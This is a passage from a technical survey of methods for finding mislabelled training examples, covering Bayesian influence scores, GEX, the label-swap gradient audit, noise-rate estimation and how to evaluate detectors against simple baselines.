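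The Bayesian scores did about as well as EK-FAC. They were slightly worse, though within the margin of error, when many training images were scored, and slightly better when few were. Both methods beat TRAK and plain gradient products, although TRAK usually averages over several networks and here had only one. EK-FAC was about five times faster, because its preparation takes little time for such a small network.

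The results varied substantially between repeats, and EK-FAC and the Bayesian scores rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the benchmark is unreliable or influence scores do not fully capture the effect of removing data. The benchmark also has little to do with memorising, because the new networks trained for only one epoch, compared with eight for the scored network, and that was probably too short to fit many wrong labels.

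Sampling scales better to large models. On language models with billions of parameters, it was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. The comparison covered only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, which favours sampling, because EK-FAC does most of its computation before the first query and so takes less time per query when there are many. Retraining such models to check accuracy would have taken too much compute, so the comparison doesn't show which method is more accurate.

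In a fine-tuning test with a language model of 14 million parameters, the Bayesian scores had a correlation of 0.110 with retraining results, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient products. The Bayesian result was the best from a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to the sampler rather than the definition of influence, and expect better samplers to remove the difference.

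### Settings, sampling bias and checks

The settings are hard to choose because $\beta$ and $\gamma$ define the distribution as well as controlling accuracy, so changing them changes what the score measures. In one comparison on ImageNet, pictures of oranges were helpful for recognising a lemon according to the Bayesian scores, but harmful according to EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because oranges help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. They suggest that their settings for the Bayesian scores may have been too coarse to show the second effect. For the same reason, anyone who uses such scores to measure harm to a trusted set could miss labelling mistakes between similar classes.

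The results on CIFAR-10 were less sensitive to the sampling parameters. Kreer and colleagues varied $n\beta$ from 100 to 3,000 and $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000. After a burn-in of 100 draws, agreement with retraining stayed stable wherever the training loss levelled off during sampling. The sampler diverged at some settings.

The step size explains how this can happen. If $\kappa' = n\beta\kappa + \gamma$ is the total curvature in some direction, the plain update produces a variance of

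$$\frac{1}{\kappa'\,(1 - \eta\kappa'/4)}$$

instead of $1/\kappa'$. With the CIFAR-10 settings, this is 2.6% too large in a flat direction. It is twice the correct value when $\eta\kappa' = 2$, and the sampler diverges at 4. With $n\beta$ = 3,000, a single direction with a curvature of 130 is enough for that. Smaller steps reduce this bias, but the parameters then take longer to explore the distribution.

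Because the sampler explores slowly, its draws resemble each other. With the CIFAR-10 settings, each step of the plain sampler removes 5% of any displacement in a flat direction. The 400 draws, from four separate runs (chains) of 100, therefore estimate a variance about as well as 20 independent draws would, with an error of around 30%. That error hardly matters when two scores differ by a factor of 4,000, but it can reorder examples near the cut-off. The speed test on large language models used 500 steps per chain and a much weaker pull. With those settings, a plain chain would reach only about half its final variance in the flat directions. These figures would differ for the version of the sampler that Kreer and colleagues recommend, which adapts the step size to each parameter.

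An example's measured influence also depends on the checkpoint. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) computed Bayesian influence at successive points in training. In a small network that learned the features of animals and plants, the example "dog" helped with "sparrow" while the network was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern over time.

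Self-influence is a variance, so it cannot be negative, but it can rise sharply when the sampler moves between two regions of the loss surface. If a share $\pi$ of the draws comes from the first region, and an example's mean losses in the two regions are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the difference between regions adds $\pi(1-\pi)(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2$ to the variance. Suppose a mislabelled example has a mean loss of 0.05 in the first region, where the network fits the wrong label, and 3 in the second, where it does not. This adds 2.18 if the draws are evenly split, 0.41 if 5% come from the second region, and nothing if no chain reaches the second region.

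Someone who uses the method can run several checks:

- Plot the training loss during sampling and discard the draws from before it levels off.
- Compute the scores separately from different chains and compare the rankings.
- Double the length of the chains, then halve the step size, and see whether the top of the list changes.
- Mislabel a few hundred examples on purpose before training and measure how high they rank.

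Chains must agree before their samples can be trusted, but agreement is not enough, because all the chains start from the same trained network and can miss the same region. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the usual guarantees of convergence may not hold for deep networks. For someone cleaning a data set, planting errors is the most useful check because it tests the whole procedure, although it reveals little about other kinds of error.

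### Langevin noise and wrong labels

Kreer and colleagues did not test their scores on wrong labels. Harutyunyan comes closer, with a score for how much unique information an example gives the network. It compares the distribution of trained parameters with and without the example. For a linearised network trained with squared error, weight decay and Langevin noise, the score is proportional to

$$(\hat w - \hat w_{-i})^T H (\hat w - \hat w_{-i})$$

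where $\hat w_{-i}$ are the best parameters without example $i$. The influence formula estimates the difference in parameters as $\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g$ (up to sign). Substituting this gives $g^T H^{-1} g$ apart from constants, so in this setting unique information is self-influence under another name.

Harutyunyan then used a related score to study wrong labels. It measures how much the network's predictions on test images change. The training sets were 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs and 1,000 of diseased cassava plants, each with 10% uniform label noise. Mislabelled images had much higher scores on average. But the scores came from a formula for linearised networks, without Langevin sampling, and the results are given as histograms, with no AUC or precision.

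The thesis does use Langevin training elsewhere, to compare bounds on the gap between training and test error. On 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, the gap after one epoch was about 0.02, while a bound designed for Langevin dynamics gave 0.45 and a bound based on the network's predictions gave 0.1. This comparison does not directly help identify wrong labels.

A simple experiment is still missing. It would compute the variance of each example's loss under Langevin sampling on a data set with known errors, and compare the AUC and average precision with those of simpler scores. Without it, the case for using the variance to detect wrong labels depends on theory and on the variance's similarity to GEX, which Kim, Kim and Yang tested on wrong labels.

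### GEX: sampling by further training

GEX starts from the finished network and continues ordinary stochastic gradient descent, saving copies $w_1, \dots, w_M$ along the way or from separate runs. The copies differ because of the random batches, without any added noise or pull towards $\hat w$. Self-influence is the average squared change in an example's loss:

$$\text{GEX}(z, z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\ell(z, w_m) - \ell(z, \hat w)\big)^2$$

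The GEX score equals the variance of the loss over the copies plus the square of the loss's average change from the finished network. Suppose the four draws in the table were copies, and the finished network's losses were 0.01 for the correct label and 0.05 for the wrong one. The scores would be 0.00025 and 1.51. GEX can also detect a wrong label whose loss rises equally in every copy, which the variance alone cannot. If the loss rose by exactly 1 in each copy, the variance would be zero but the GEX score would be 1.

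The method grew out of a link to the Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution of plausible parameters with a bell curve centred on $\hat w$ and with covariance $H^{-1}$. Kim and colleagues replace each loss with a straight-line approximation, so that a move from $\hat w$ to $w$ changes it by $g^T(w - \hat w)$. The average product of the changes for two examples is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g^T (w - \hat w)(w - \hat w)^T g'\big] = g^T H^{-1} g'$$

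which is the classical influence formula. The formula is therefore already an average over sampled parameters, but with linearised losses.

Keeping the bell curve but using the real losses failed in a test by Kim and colleagues. They used points from two circles, with ten isolated points added in the middle. Retraining without each point in turn gave the isolated ones clearly higher self-influence, and GEX separated them perfectly. The Laplace version with real losses had an AUC of 0.07 with light damping and 0 with heavy damping, far worse than chance. The bell curve is widest in the flat directions. Linearised losses do not change in these directions because the gradients have no component there, but real losses change a great deal when the parameters move that far. Langevin dynamics is less exposed to this problem because every step uses the actual gradient, which pushes the parameters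 back where the loss rises.

### The single-peak argument

Kim and colleagues also give a reason to distrust any self-influence score of the form $g^T M g$, which includes the influence formula and, at a single checkpoint, TracIn. Suppose the gradients of all the training examples follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If $M$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i \ge 0$, the score is $\sum_i \lambda_i (g^T u_i)^2$. Each $g^T u_i$ is normally distributed, and they conclude that a weighted sum of the squares has a distribution with a single peak. The scores of correctly and wrongly labelled examples then share that peak, whereas the true effects of retraining may form two.

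The proof's weak point is its assumption that the pooled gradients follow a single bell curve. If wrong labels produce larger gradients, they follow a mixture of two bell curves, and the proof does not apply. For example, if the gradients have 100 independent components, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for right labels and 1 for wrong ones, their squared lengths cluster around 1 and 100. Yet in any single direction the gradients still form one symmetrical hump around zero, much like the histograms that Kim and colleagues present as evidence. Kim and colleagues also cite p-values of 0.00 from a normality test, but a low p-value in such a test normally counts against a bell curve.

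Scores that form a single peak can still rank examples well, because wrong labels can fill the peak's upper tail. In the MNIST experiment that illustrates the argument, the scores from a compressed version of TracIn formed one peak and still had an AUC of 0.97. The main practical drawback is that the scores have no natural gap at which to set a cut-off. The argument is therefore better read as an explanation of why some scores overlap than as proof that gradient products must fail.

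### How well GEX finds wrong labels

The evidence from detecting mislabelled examples is much stronger. Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on each data set, then made 32 copies by further training. The table gives AUC and average precision in per cent. "Arnoldi" projects gradients onto the directions of strongest curvature. EL2N is the average length of $p - y$ after 20 epochs, taken over five separate training runs.

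| Data set | GEX | GEX, linearised losses | TracIn | Arnoldi | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% random errors | 99.74 / 98.31 | 64.11 / 18.34 | 89.89 / 43.21 | 61.64 / 17.05 | 98.29 / 95.82 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% random errors | 99.33 / 96.08 | 76.06 / 22.26 | 75.53 / 22.25 | 77.20 / 22.61 | 96.42 / 73.82 |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 96.20 / 94.89 | 56.88 / 45.67 | 76.48 / 64.69 | 56.83 / 45.63 | 93.57 / 91.26 |
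| CIFAR-100N | 89.76 / 86.30 | 65.68 / 52.66 | 68.91 / 55.86 | 66.57 / 53.26 | 84.65 / 77.26 |

On CIFAR-10 with random label errors, GEX ranks about 120 of the 45,000 correctly labelled images above an average mislabelled one, while TracIn ranks about 4,500 above it. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, GEX ranks roughly 3,000 correctly labelled images above an average mislabelled one.

The version with linearised losses uses the same 32 copies but replaces each change in loss with a gradient product. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 is only 64%, so GEX's advantage comes from measuring the real losses, not from the copies alone. Kim and colleagues suggest that further training hardly affects typical examples but disturbs those the network had to memorise.

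TracIn might have done better with other checkpoints. Its compressed version, whose AUC was within a point of full TracIn's on all four data sets, used five checkpoints from the second half of training, when the network had probably already fitted many of the wrong labels. EL2N, which measures errors early in training, comes much closer to GEX, particularly on CIFAR-10. But EL2N needs new training runs, while GEX works with a network someone else has trained, as long as the training data are available.

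GEX also performed well in larger and noisier tests. On ImageNet with 10% of the labels corrupted, its AUC with a vision transformer was 99.4%, compared with 87.3% for EL2N. On CIFAR-10 with 30% random errors, its AUC was 99.7%. Kim and colleagues also used the copies to measure each example's influence on the CIFAR-10 test images, but the AUC fell to 86.8%, so self-influence detected the errors better even though it used no clean labels.

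Using four copies instead of 32 lowered average precision only from 98.3% to 96.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.1% to 93.0% on CIFAR-100, so a user short of computing time can start with four or eight.

Kim and colleagues give no guarantee of how closely GEX approximates retraining, and they did not test pair noise. Consistent confusion probably makes GEX less accurate, as it does other self-influence scores, because further training reinforces a wrong label that most similar images share. GEX scores can also flag examples that are unusual but correctly labelled. In a mixture of MNIST digits and photographed house numbers with no added errors, the scores separated the two sources with an AUC of 73%.

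## Finding wrong labels after the network has fitted them

Once a network has fitted a wrong label, it predicts that label confidently, and the example's loss and gradient become about as small as those of a correctly labelled one. A detector can avoid this problem by using a checkpoint from before the network fitted the label. If only the finished network is available, the pattern of the gradient still carries information even though the gradient is small.

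### Why the usual scores fade

Each class has the coefficient $p_c - y_c$ in the gradient. This is $-(1 - p_y)$ for the labelled class, and the coefficients of the other classes add up to $1 - p_y$. If $p_y$ rises from 0.5 to 0.999 and nothing else changes, the gradient becomes 500 times shorter. Self-influence contains the gradient twice, so it becomes 250,000 times smaller. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.001.

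Once the network has fitted both right and wrong labels, small differences in confidence decide which examples score higher, so wrong labels may no longer rank above right ones. An unusual photograph whose correct label has a probability of 0.99 gets about 100 times the self-influence of a mislabelled one at 0.999, other things being equal.

The real effect of removing the example does not shrink in this way. In the earlier example with five numbers, training on the 12 reduced the model's error on it only from 10 to 8, and the influence formula came within 30% of the true effect. A more flexible model might also have an error of 10 without the example, but an error of only 0.1 after training on it. Removing the example would then raise the loss on it by 50, but the formula gives an increase of only 0.01.

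Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this the low-loss penalty. In one test they added 150 handwritten zeros to 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes. Standard influence estimators failed to rank the zeros as influential on the network's predictions for other zeros. Dividing each gradient by its length improved the ranking, and in the best case raised the area under the precision–recall curve 25-fold. Doing the same for self-influence would make every score 1, because the dot product of a length-1 vector with itself is always 1, so a detector that ignores length has to compare each gradient with something other than itself.

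### Using the network before it fits the errors

The simplest solution is to save a copy of the network early in training. On the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, Li and colleagues found that the plain loss of a vision transformer identified wrong labels with an AUC of 0.980 after two epochs, but only 0.757 after 40.

*MisDetect* builds a whole procedure on early loss. Deng, Chai and colleagues (2024) train the network for three epochs at a time and then do the following:

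1. Put every example whose loss is more than one standard deviation above the mean into a pool of suspects, and every example more than one standard deviation below it into a clean pool.
2. Train a model on the clean pool and estimate how far its parameters would move if each suspect were added.
3. Flag a fixed number of the suspects that would move the parameters furthest, and remove them from the training data.

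The model in step 2 has not fitted the suspects' labels because it has not trained on them. But an unusual image with a correct label can also move the parameters a long way, so this check shares a weakness with self-influence.

The loop must end before the network starts to fit the remaining errors. Deng and colleagues divide each example's loss by the total and compute the entropy of these shares. Suppose ten images all start with a loss of 1, which gives an entropy of 3.32 bits. Once the network has learned the eight correctly labelled images, each of them has a loss of 0.1, the two mislabelled images each have a loss of 2, and the entropy is 1.98 bits. If the network then fits the two errors, all the losses are 0.1 and the entropy returns to 3.32 bits. The loop therefore stops once the entropy has risen for three epochs in a row. A second classifier then decides about the images in neither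 group, using the features and early losses of each image and its 20 nearest neighbours.

With 20% of the labels changed at random, *MisDetect* reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.862 on CIFAR-10 and 0.794 on CIFAR-100. Using early loss after a single round gave 0.617 and 0.511. The method needs a rough estimate of the noise rate in advance to set how many examples to remove in each round. For a rate between 10% and 30%, Deng and colleagues remove 4% of the data each time. They suggest having experts check a small sample to find the range.

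The main weakness of any method that relies on early loss is the difficulty of choosing when to measure it. As *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) points out, after too few epochs the network has not yet learned the correct labels, and after too many it has fitted wrong ones. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) describes a way to choose when to stop by tracking how the network's predictions change between epochs, which requires no held-out images.

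Other detectors record the whole course of training, so they don't depend on one well-chosen epoch:

- *Late Stopping* (2023) counts how many epochs an example needs before the network consistently predicts its given label.
- *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) saves each image's loss after every epoch and extracts six features, such as the average loss and the position of the largest drop.
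- Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, add up a signed measure of how uncertain the predictions are over training. The uncertainty falls steadily for correct labels and stays relatively high for wrong ones. They tested this on four sets of medical images.

All of these methods need records saved during training, so someone who has only the finished network and its training data would have to train again.

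### The label-swap audit

The label-swap audit, from *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, needs only the finished network and its labelled training examples. Li and colleagues compute gradients for a set of monitored parameters, the output layers inside the last four blocks of the network. For each example $i$:

1. Compute the gradient $g_i(y)$ of the loss with the given label $y$. Drop the signs and divide by the sum of the entries: $q_i(y) = |g_i(y)| / \|g_i(y)\|_1$. This is the gradient allocation. It shows which parameters the example would change most, but not how strongly.
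2. For each class $c$, average the allocations of all the examples labelled $c$ to get $\mu_c$.
3. Measure how much better the allocation matches its own class than any other. The margin is

$$m_i(y) = \cos(q_i(y), \mu_y) - \max_{c \ne y} \cos(q_i(y), \mu_c)$$

where example $i$ is left out of its own class average.

4. Take the other class $a$ whose average is most similar, give the example that label instead, and compute the new allocation and margin.
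5. Flag the example if $m_i(a) > m_i(y)$. The class $a$ is the suggested correction.

The rule compares two numbers for the same example, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

It works because a layer's gradient combines what enters the layer with the error that comes back to it. The input depends mainly on the image, and the error depends on the label. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Cats produce inputs in the proportion 3:1 and dogs 1:3, and the errors for the labels "cat" and "dog" have the same proportions. Multiplying each error by each input gives four entries:

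| Image | Label | Allocation × 16 | Similarity to "cat" average | Similarity to "dog" average | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | (9, 3, 3, 1) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| dog | dog | (1, 3, 3, 9) | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| cat | dog | (3, 1, 9, 3) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The mislabelled cat fits neither class. Relabelling it "cat" raises its margin from 0 to 0.64, so the audit flags it. For a correctly labelled cat, swapping the label to "dog" lowers the margin from 0.64 to 0, and the audit leaves it alone. (The example assumes that other classes are less similar and that the averages come almost entirely from correct labels.)

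### Why the allocation does not fade

The proof that fitting cancels out is short. Let $f_c$ be the logit of class $c$, and let $r_c = p_c/(1 - p_y)$ be the share of the remaining probability that goes to class $c$. Then

$$\nabla \ell(y) = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\nabla f_c = -(1 - p_y)\Big(\nabla f_y - \sum_{c \ne y} r_c \nabla f_c\Big)$$

The factor $1 - p_y$ multiplies every entry of the gradient, so dividing the absolute value of each entry by the sum of the absolute values removes it. Suppose the network gives a cat labelled "dog" probabilities of 0.4 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 0.1 for ship before it fits the label, and 0.0008, 0.999 and 0.0002 afterwards. The gradient at the logits shrinks from (0.4, −0.5, 0.1) to (0.0008, −0.001, 0.0002), but both have the allocation (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).

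The two-class version appears in an earlier paper from the same group, *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that the cancelled factor is at most $e^{-\varphi}$, where $\varphi$ is the lead of the labelled class's logit, so the factor shrinks exponentially as the lead grows. The group used allocations to study why a gap opens between training and validation accuracy, and did not look for wrong labels.

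With only two classes, swapping the label adds no information, because it only rescales the gradient and reverses its sign, and neither change affects the allocation. The audit therefore only measures which class average the example resembles more.

The proof covers only the factor $1 - p_y$. Training also changes the shares $r_c$ and the gradients of the logits, so experiments are needed to test whether the pattern survives, and the result depends on the layer. Over 11 sets of noisy labels, auditing the final classification layer alone gave a mean AUC of 0.957 after two epochs but 0.654 after 40. After 40 epochs, auditing the last block alone gave 0.932, and auditing four blocks gave 0.958. Fitting seems to change the final features most, so an audit has to use earlier layers.

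Removing the signs and removing the size of the gradient, the two parts of the normalisation, also both matter. On the "Worst" labels, the full audit had an AUC of 0.965. Keeping the signs lowered it to 0.765, and keeping the size lowered it to 0.784. Li, Fan and colleagues explain that the signs depend on the label and can flip for the same example between nearby checkpoints.

### How well it finds fitted errors

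Li and colleagues fine-tuned the two pretrained networks from the earlier section, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, on 11 sets of noisy labels, giving 22 settings with five runs each. They audited 5,000 random training images per run. After 40 epochs the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels in most settings. "Self-influence" here is the squared length of the gradient, without a Hessian, and TracIn adds it up over five checkpoints. These are some of the AUCs:

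| Network and labels | Loss, epoch 40 | Self-influence, epoch 40 | Audit, epoch 40 | TracIn | Loss, epoch 2 | Audit, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.958 | 0.987 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10N Worst | 0.757 | 0.747 | 0.965 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.992 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 0.757 | 0.734 | 0.995 | 0.842 | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-100N | 0.799 | 0.797 | 0.912 | 0.920 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
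| ConvNeXt-T, CIFAR-10N Worst | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.954 | 0.948 | 0.981 | 0.989 |
| ConvNeXt-T, CIFAR-100N | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.918 | 0.917 | 0.910 |

On the "Worst" labels, detection performance using the finished networks' loss, gradient length or self-influence fell to between 0.73 and 0.76, while the audit stayed at 0.95 or above. The results for these three scores were within 0.03 of each other in all 22 settings, as expected if $1 - p_y$ dominates all three. In every setting, the audit beat all other scores computed from only the finished network.

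Over the 22 settings, the audit had a mean AUC of 0.949 and TracIn 0.935, a difference that was not statistically significant. The audit did better in all ten settings with uniform noise, averaging 0.989 against 0.925. TracIn did better in nine of the 12 settings with human or web labels, averaging 0.944 against 0.916. For ordinary human mistakes, using saved early checkpoints is therefore probably better than auditing the finished network. Even the plain loss at epoch 2 beat that audit in five of the six rows above.

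The results are different with pair noise. When 40% of the labels in five CIFAR-10 classes were moved to a similar class, the audit had an AUC of 0.992 and TracIn 0.909. On CIFAR-100, with 40% of every class moved to another class in the same superclass, the AUCs were 0.935 and 0.709, respectively. Early checkpoints are less useful with this noise because the network starts to fit plausible errors almost immediately. On the 1,000 species with labels moved to a related species, the audit's AUC rose from 0.756 after two epochs to 0.852 after 40.

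All the image networks in these tests were pretrained, so it is unclear how well the audit works on a network trained from random parameters. The audit also worked less well on text. Its mean AUC over nine text settings was 0.723, compared with 0.760 for TracIn and at most 0.58 for the other scores computed from the finished model.

Auditing 5,000 images with ViT-S took 14 seconds, about a hundredth of the training time, and about 50 examples per class were enough. The audit can also run where the data must stay with their owner, who sends an auditor only a few similarity values per example (24 for CIFAR-10). A decoder trained to reconstruct images from these values identified the right image among 1,000 candidates in 0.67% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance.

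### Estimating how many labels are wrong

The share of examples that the audit flags serves as an estimate of the noise rate. Let $\rho$ be the true rate, $R$ the recall and $P$ the precision. The flagged wrong labels make up a share $\rho R$ of all examples, and they are a share $P$ of everything flagged, so

$$\text{estimated rate} = \rho\,\frac{R}{P}$$

For ViT-S on the "Worst" labels, 39.4% of the audited labels were wrong, the recall was 0.716 and the precision 0.973. The formula gives 29%, and the audit's estimate was 28.9%. The estimate is too low whenever recall is below precision, which is the usual case for a network that has fitted its errors, because the audit then misses many wrong labels but rarely flags a right one. These are the estimates for ViT-S, in per cent:

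| Labels | True rate | Estimate, epoch 2 | Estimate, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 0 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10N Aggregate | 8.3 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10N Worst | 39.4 | 38.8 | 28.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% uniform | 58.4 | 59.2 | 54.8 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3 | 40.3 | 19.2 |
| Food-101N (web photographs of dishes) | 19.2 | 36.1 | 13.1 |

After 40 epochs on these CIFAR sets, the network's prediction differed from the label for at most 1.9% of images, even when more than half the labels were wrong.

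Early estimates can be far too high on harder data sets. After two epochs, the network had not learned all the classes of CIFAR-100, and the audit flagged many of the images that the network still got wrong. Training accuracy on the given labels shows whether an overestimate is likely. If that accuracy is close to 100%, the estimate is usually a lower bound.

The estimate is sometimes too high. On the 1,000 species with 40% random errors, the finished network's estimate was 42.5%, because the recall of 0.974 exceeded the precision of 0.916. Multiplying the estimate by the precision gives a safer figure, here 38.9%, which equals $\rho R$ and so cannot exceed the true rate. The precision is unknown in practice, but checking a random sample of the flagged examples gives an estimate of it.

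The audit is worse at finding errors between classes that are easy to confuse. In CIFAR-100N, 35% of the wrong labels name another class in the same superclass, such as one kind of tree for another. With ViT-S, the audit found 28% of these and 54% of the rest. On the 1,000 species, Li and colleagues measured a recall of 97% when the wrong label was a random species and 49% when it was a related one.

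The example with two inputs and two outputs shows why. Suppose the two inputs are in the ratio 3:1 for oaks and 2:1 for maples, and the two errors are in the same ratios. The two class averages then have a similarity of 0.98, and correcting an oak labelled "maple" raises its margin by only 0.02, compared with 0.64 for the cat. Ordinary differences between oaks can easily be larger than that. A low estimate on a data set with many similar classes is therefore weak evidence that its labels are good.

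## Testing a detector and comparing it with simpler scores

Most published tests of detectors use data in which at least 10% of the labels are wrong. In practice errors are often rarer, and the same detector then raises more false alarms for each error it finds. Anyone choosing a detector should therefore test it on their own data and compare it with a few simple scores, which sometimes beat more elaborate ones.

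### When errors are rare

Suppose that 2% of the labels in a set of 100,000 images are wrong, and that a detector flags 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. It then flags 1,800 of the 2,000 errors, but also 9,800 of the 98,000 correct labels, so its precision is 1,800/11,600, or 15.5%. If 40% of the labels were wrong, the same detector would have a precision of 86%. In general, with a noise rate $\rho$, a recall $r$ and a share $f$ of right labels flagged,

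$$\text{precision} = \frac{\rho r}{\rho r + (1-\rho) f}$$

To reach a precision of 90% at the 2% noise rate without losing recall, the detector could flag only 0.2% of the right labels.

A reviewer does not have to check everything the detector flags. If the scores of right and wrong labels follow two bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUC of 0.965, and the results depend on how far down the list the reviewer goes:

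| Images reviewed | Errors found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 455 | 91% |
| 2,000 | 1,147 | 57% |
| 11,600 | 1,800 | 15.5% |

The most useful figure to report is therefore the precision at the number of images someone has time to review.

### A test with planted errors

1. Change the labels of a few hundred random examples and store the list of changes separately.
2. Train on the altered data and compute every score, including the simple ones. Do not use the list for anything at this stage, including the choice of settings or cut-offs.
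3. Use the list to count the planted errors among the top-ranked examples.
4. Repeat with new errors and new random seeds.

With 200 planted errors and a true recall of 80%, one run measures recall with a standard error of about 3 points.

The planted errors should resemble the real ones. The easiest way is to swap labels only between similar classes. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022) swaps them within each of the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100. Li, Zheng and colleagues instead train a classifier and use its confusion matrix $T$, giving an example of class $a$ the wrong label $b$ with a probability proportional to $\exp(T_{ab})$. The result depends heavily on the scale of $T$. If the entries are shares between 0 and 1, a class predicted for 20% of melanomas is only 1.22 times as likely to be chosen as one never predicted for them, so the noise is almost uniform.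 If they are counts, nearly all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. Making the probability proportional to $T_{ab}$ itself avoids both problems.

A real data set also has errors of its own, so someone must check the top-ranked examples that are not on the list before counting them as false alarms. Li and colleagues ran a detector called confident learning on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, which they treated as clean, and it flagged 4.6% of the images. But nearly 6% of the test labels in CIFAR-100 are wrong, so many of the flagged images may have been mislabelled.

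The number of repeats needed depends on the task. Over five training runs with the same wrong labels, the AUC of the label-swap audit ranged only from 0.961 to 0.969 on the "Worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, but from 0.601 to 0.837 on a text task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Runs that reuse the same wrong labels don't measure how much the result depends on which examples are mislabelled.

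Some published results use a cut-off based on the true noise rate, which someone with real data does not know. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) report F1 scores this way in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*. If a detector flags exactly as many examples as there are errors, precision, recall and F1 are all equal. Such a cut-off is still a fair way to compare rankings.

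### Simple scores and what they need

Four simple scores use only the network's predictions. The table shows these scores for three images labelled "dog". The network gives the first image probabilities of 0.98 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0.01 for ship. In the same order, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 for the second image, and 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 for the third.

| Score | Typical cat (wrong label) | Unusual dog | Typical dog | Predictions needed |
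|---|---|---|---|---|
| loss | 4.61 | 0.92 | 0.03 | one early checkpoint |
| error norm (EL2N) | 1.39 | 0.79 | 0.04 | early epochs, ideally of several runs |
| margin | −4.58 | −0.22 | 3.88 | every epoch |
| signed entropy | −0.11 | −0.94 | 0.15 | every epoch |

High values of the loss and the error norm are suspicious, as are low values of the margin and the signed entropy.

The error norm has the same formula as the LIMIT score, $\|p - y\|$, but uses the classifier's own probabilities.

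The margin is the logit of the given label minus the highest other logit. In 2020, Pleiss and colleagues introduced the average of this margin over training as the "area under the margin", or AUM. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains how to set a cut-off. One gives some training examples a deliberately false label and uses the 99th percentile of their AUM values as the cut-off. Any example below it counts as mislabelled.

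Signed entropy is the entropy of the prediction, with a minus sign if the predicted class differs from the label. Li, Zheng and colleagues add it up over all epochs. It can be misleading at a single epoch. In the table, the network predicts with high confidence that the first image is a cat, so the entropy is small and the wrong label looks less suspicious than the unusual dog. Summing over training should help, because the network's prediction usually comes to match the label of a hard image but differs from a wrong label for longer.

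Their cut-off also uses false labels. They move one example in $K+1$ to a made-up class, and flag every remaining example whose sum is below the average for this class. If real errors had the same distribution of scores as the false labels, a cut-off at the average would miss about half of them, while AUM's 99th percentile would catch nearly all but also flag more correct labels. Both cut-offs rely on labels that fit no image, so they suit random errors better than plausible ones.

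Nearest-neighbour scores compare an image's label with the labels of the images that have the most similar features. In *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the share of neighbours with a different label as the score. The number of neighbours is the square root of the class size, so it is 71 for a class of 5,000 images and 10 for a class of 100. In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) look for neighbours in a small auxiliary data set and propose the neighbours' most common label as the correction.

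These scores need only one trained network, but flagging every image whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours fails when errors are common. With 60% uniform noise, even a correctly labelled image has mostly mislabelled neighbours. Li and colleagues found that a majority vote of ten neighbours flagged 85% of the images when 58% were mislabelled.

Confident learning, introduced by Northcutt and colleagues, uses predictions for images that the network has not trained on:

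1. Divide the data into parts, or folds, and predict each fold with a network trained on the others. This is called cross-fitting.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over all the examples that carry its label. This is the class's threshold.
3. Count an example as a probable error if its probability for some other class reaches that class's threshold and it is the most probable of the classes that reach theirs.

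Suppose the threshold is 0.7 for cats and 0.6 for dogs. An image labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.65 for dog is a probable error. If its probabilities were 0.55 for dog and 0.40 for cat, neither would reach its threshold, so the image would not count as an error even though the network predicts a dog. The counts also give an estimate of how often each class is mistaken for each other class. To rank examples, one can use self-confidence, the predicted probability of the given label.

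The method needs one extra training run per fold. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) points out that cross-fitting is optional, so the method could use predictions from ordinary training instead. But it would then find few errors if the network had fitted the wrong labels.

### When a simple score wins

In Kim and colleagues' tests of GEX, described earlier, the error norm beat every influence score based on gradient products. On CIFAR-10 with 10% random label errors, the error norm had an AUC of 98.3%. Even a nearest-neighbour score beat TracIn, with an AUC of 92.5%.

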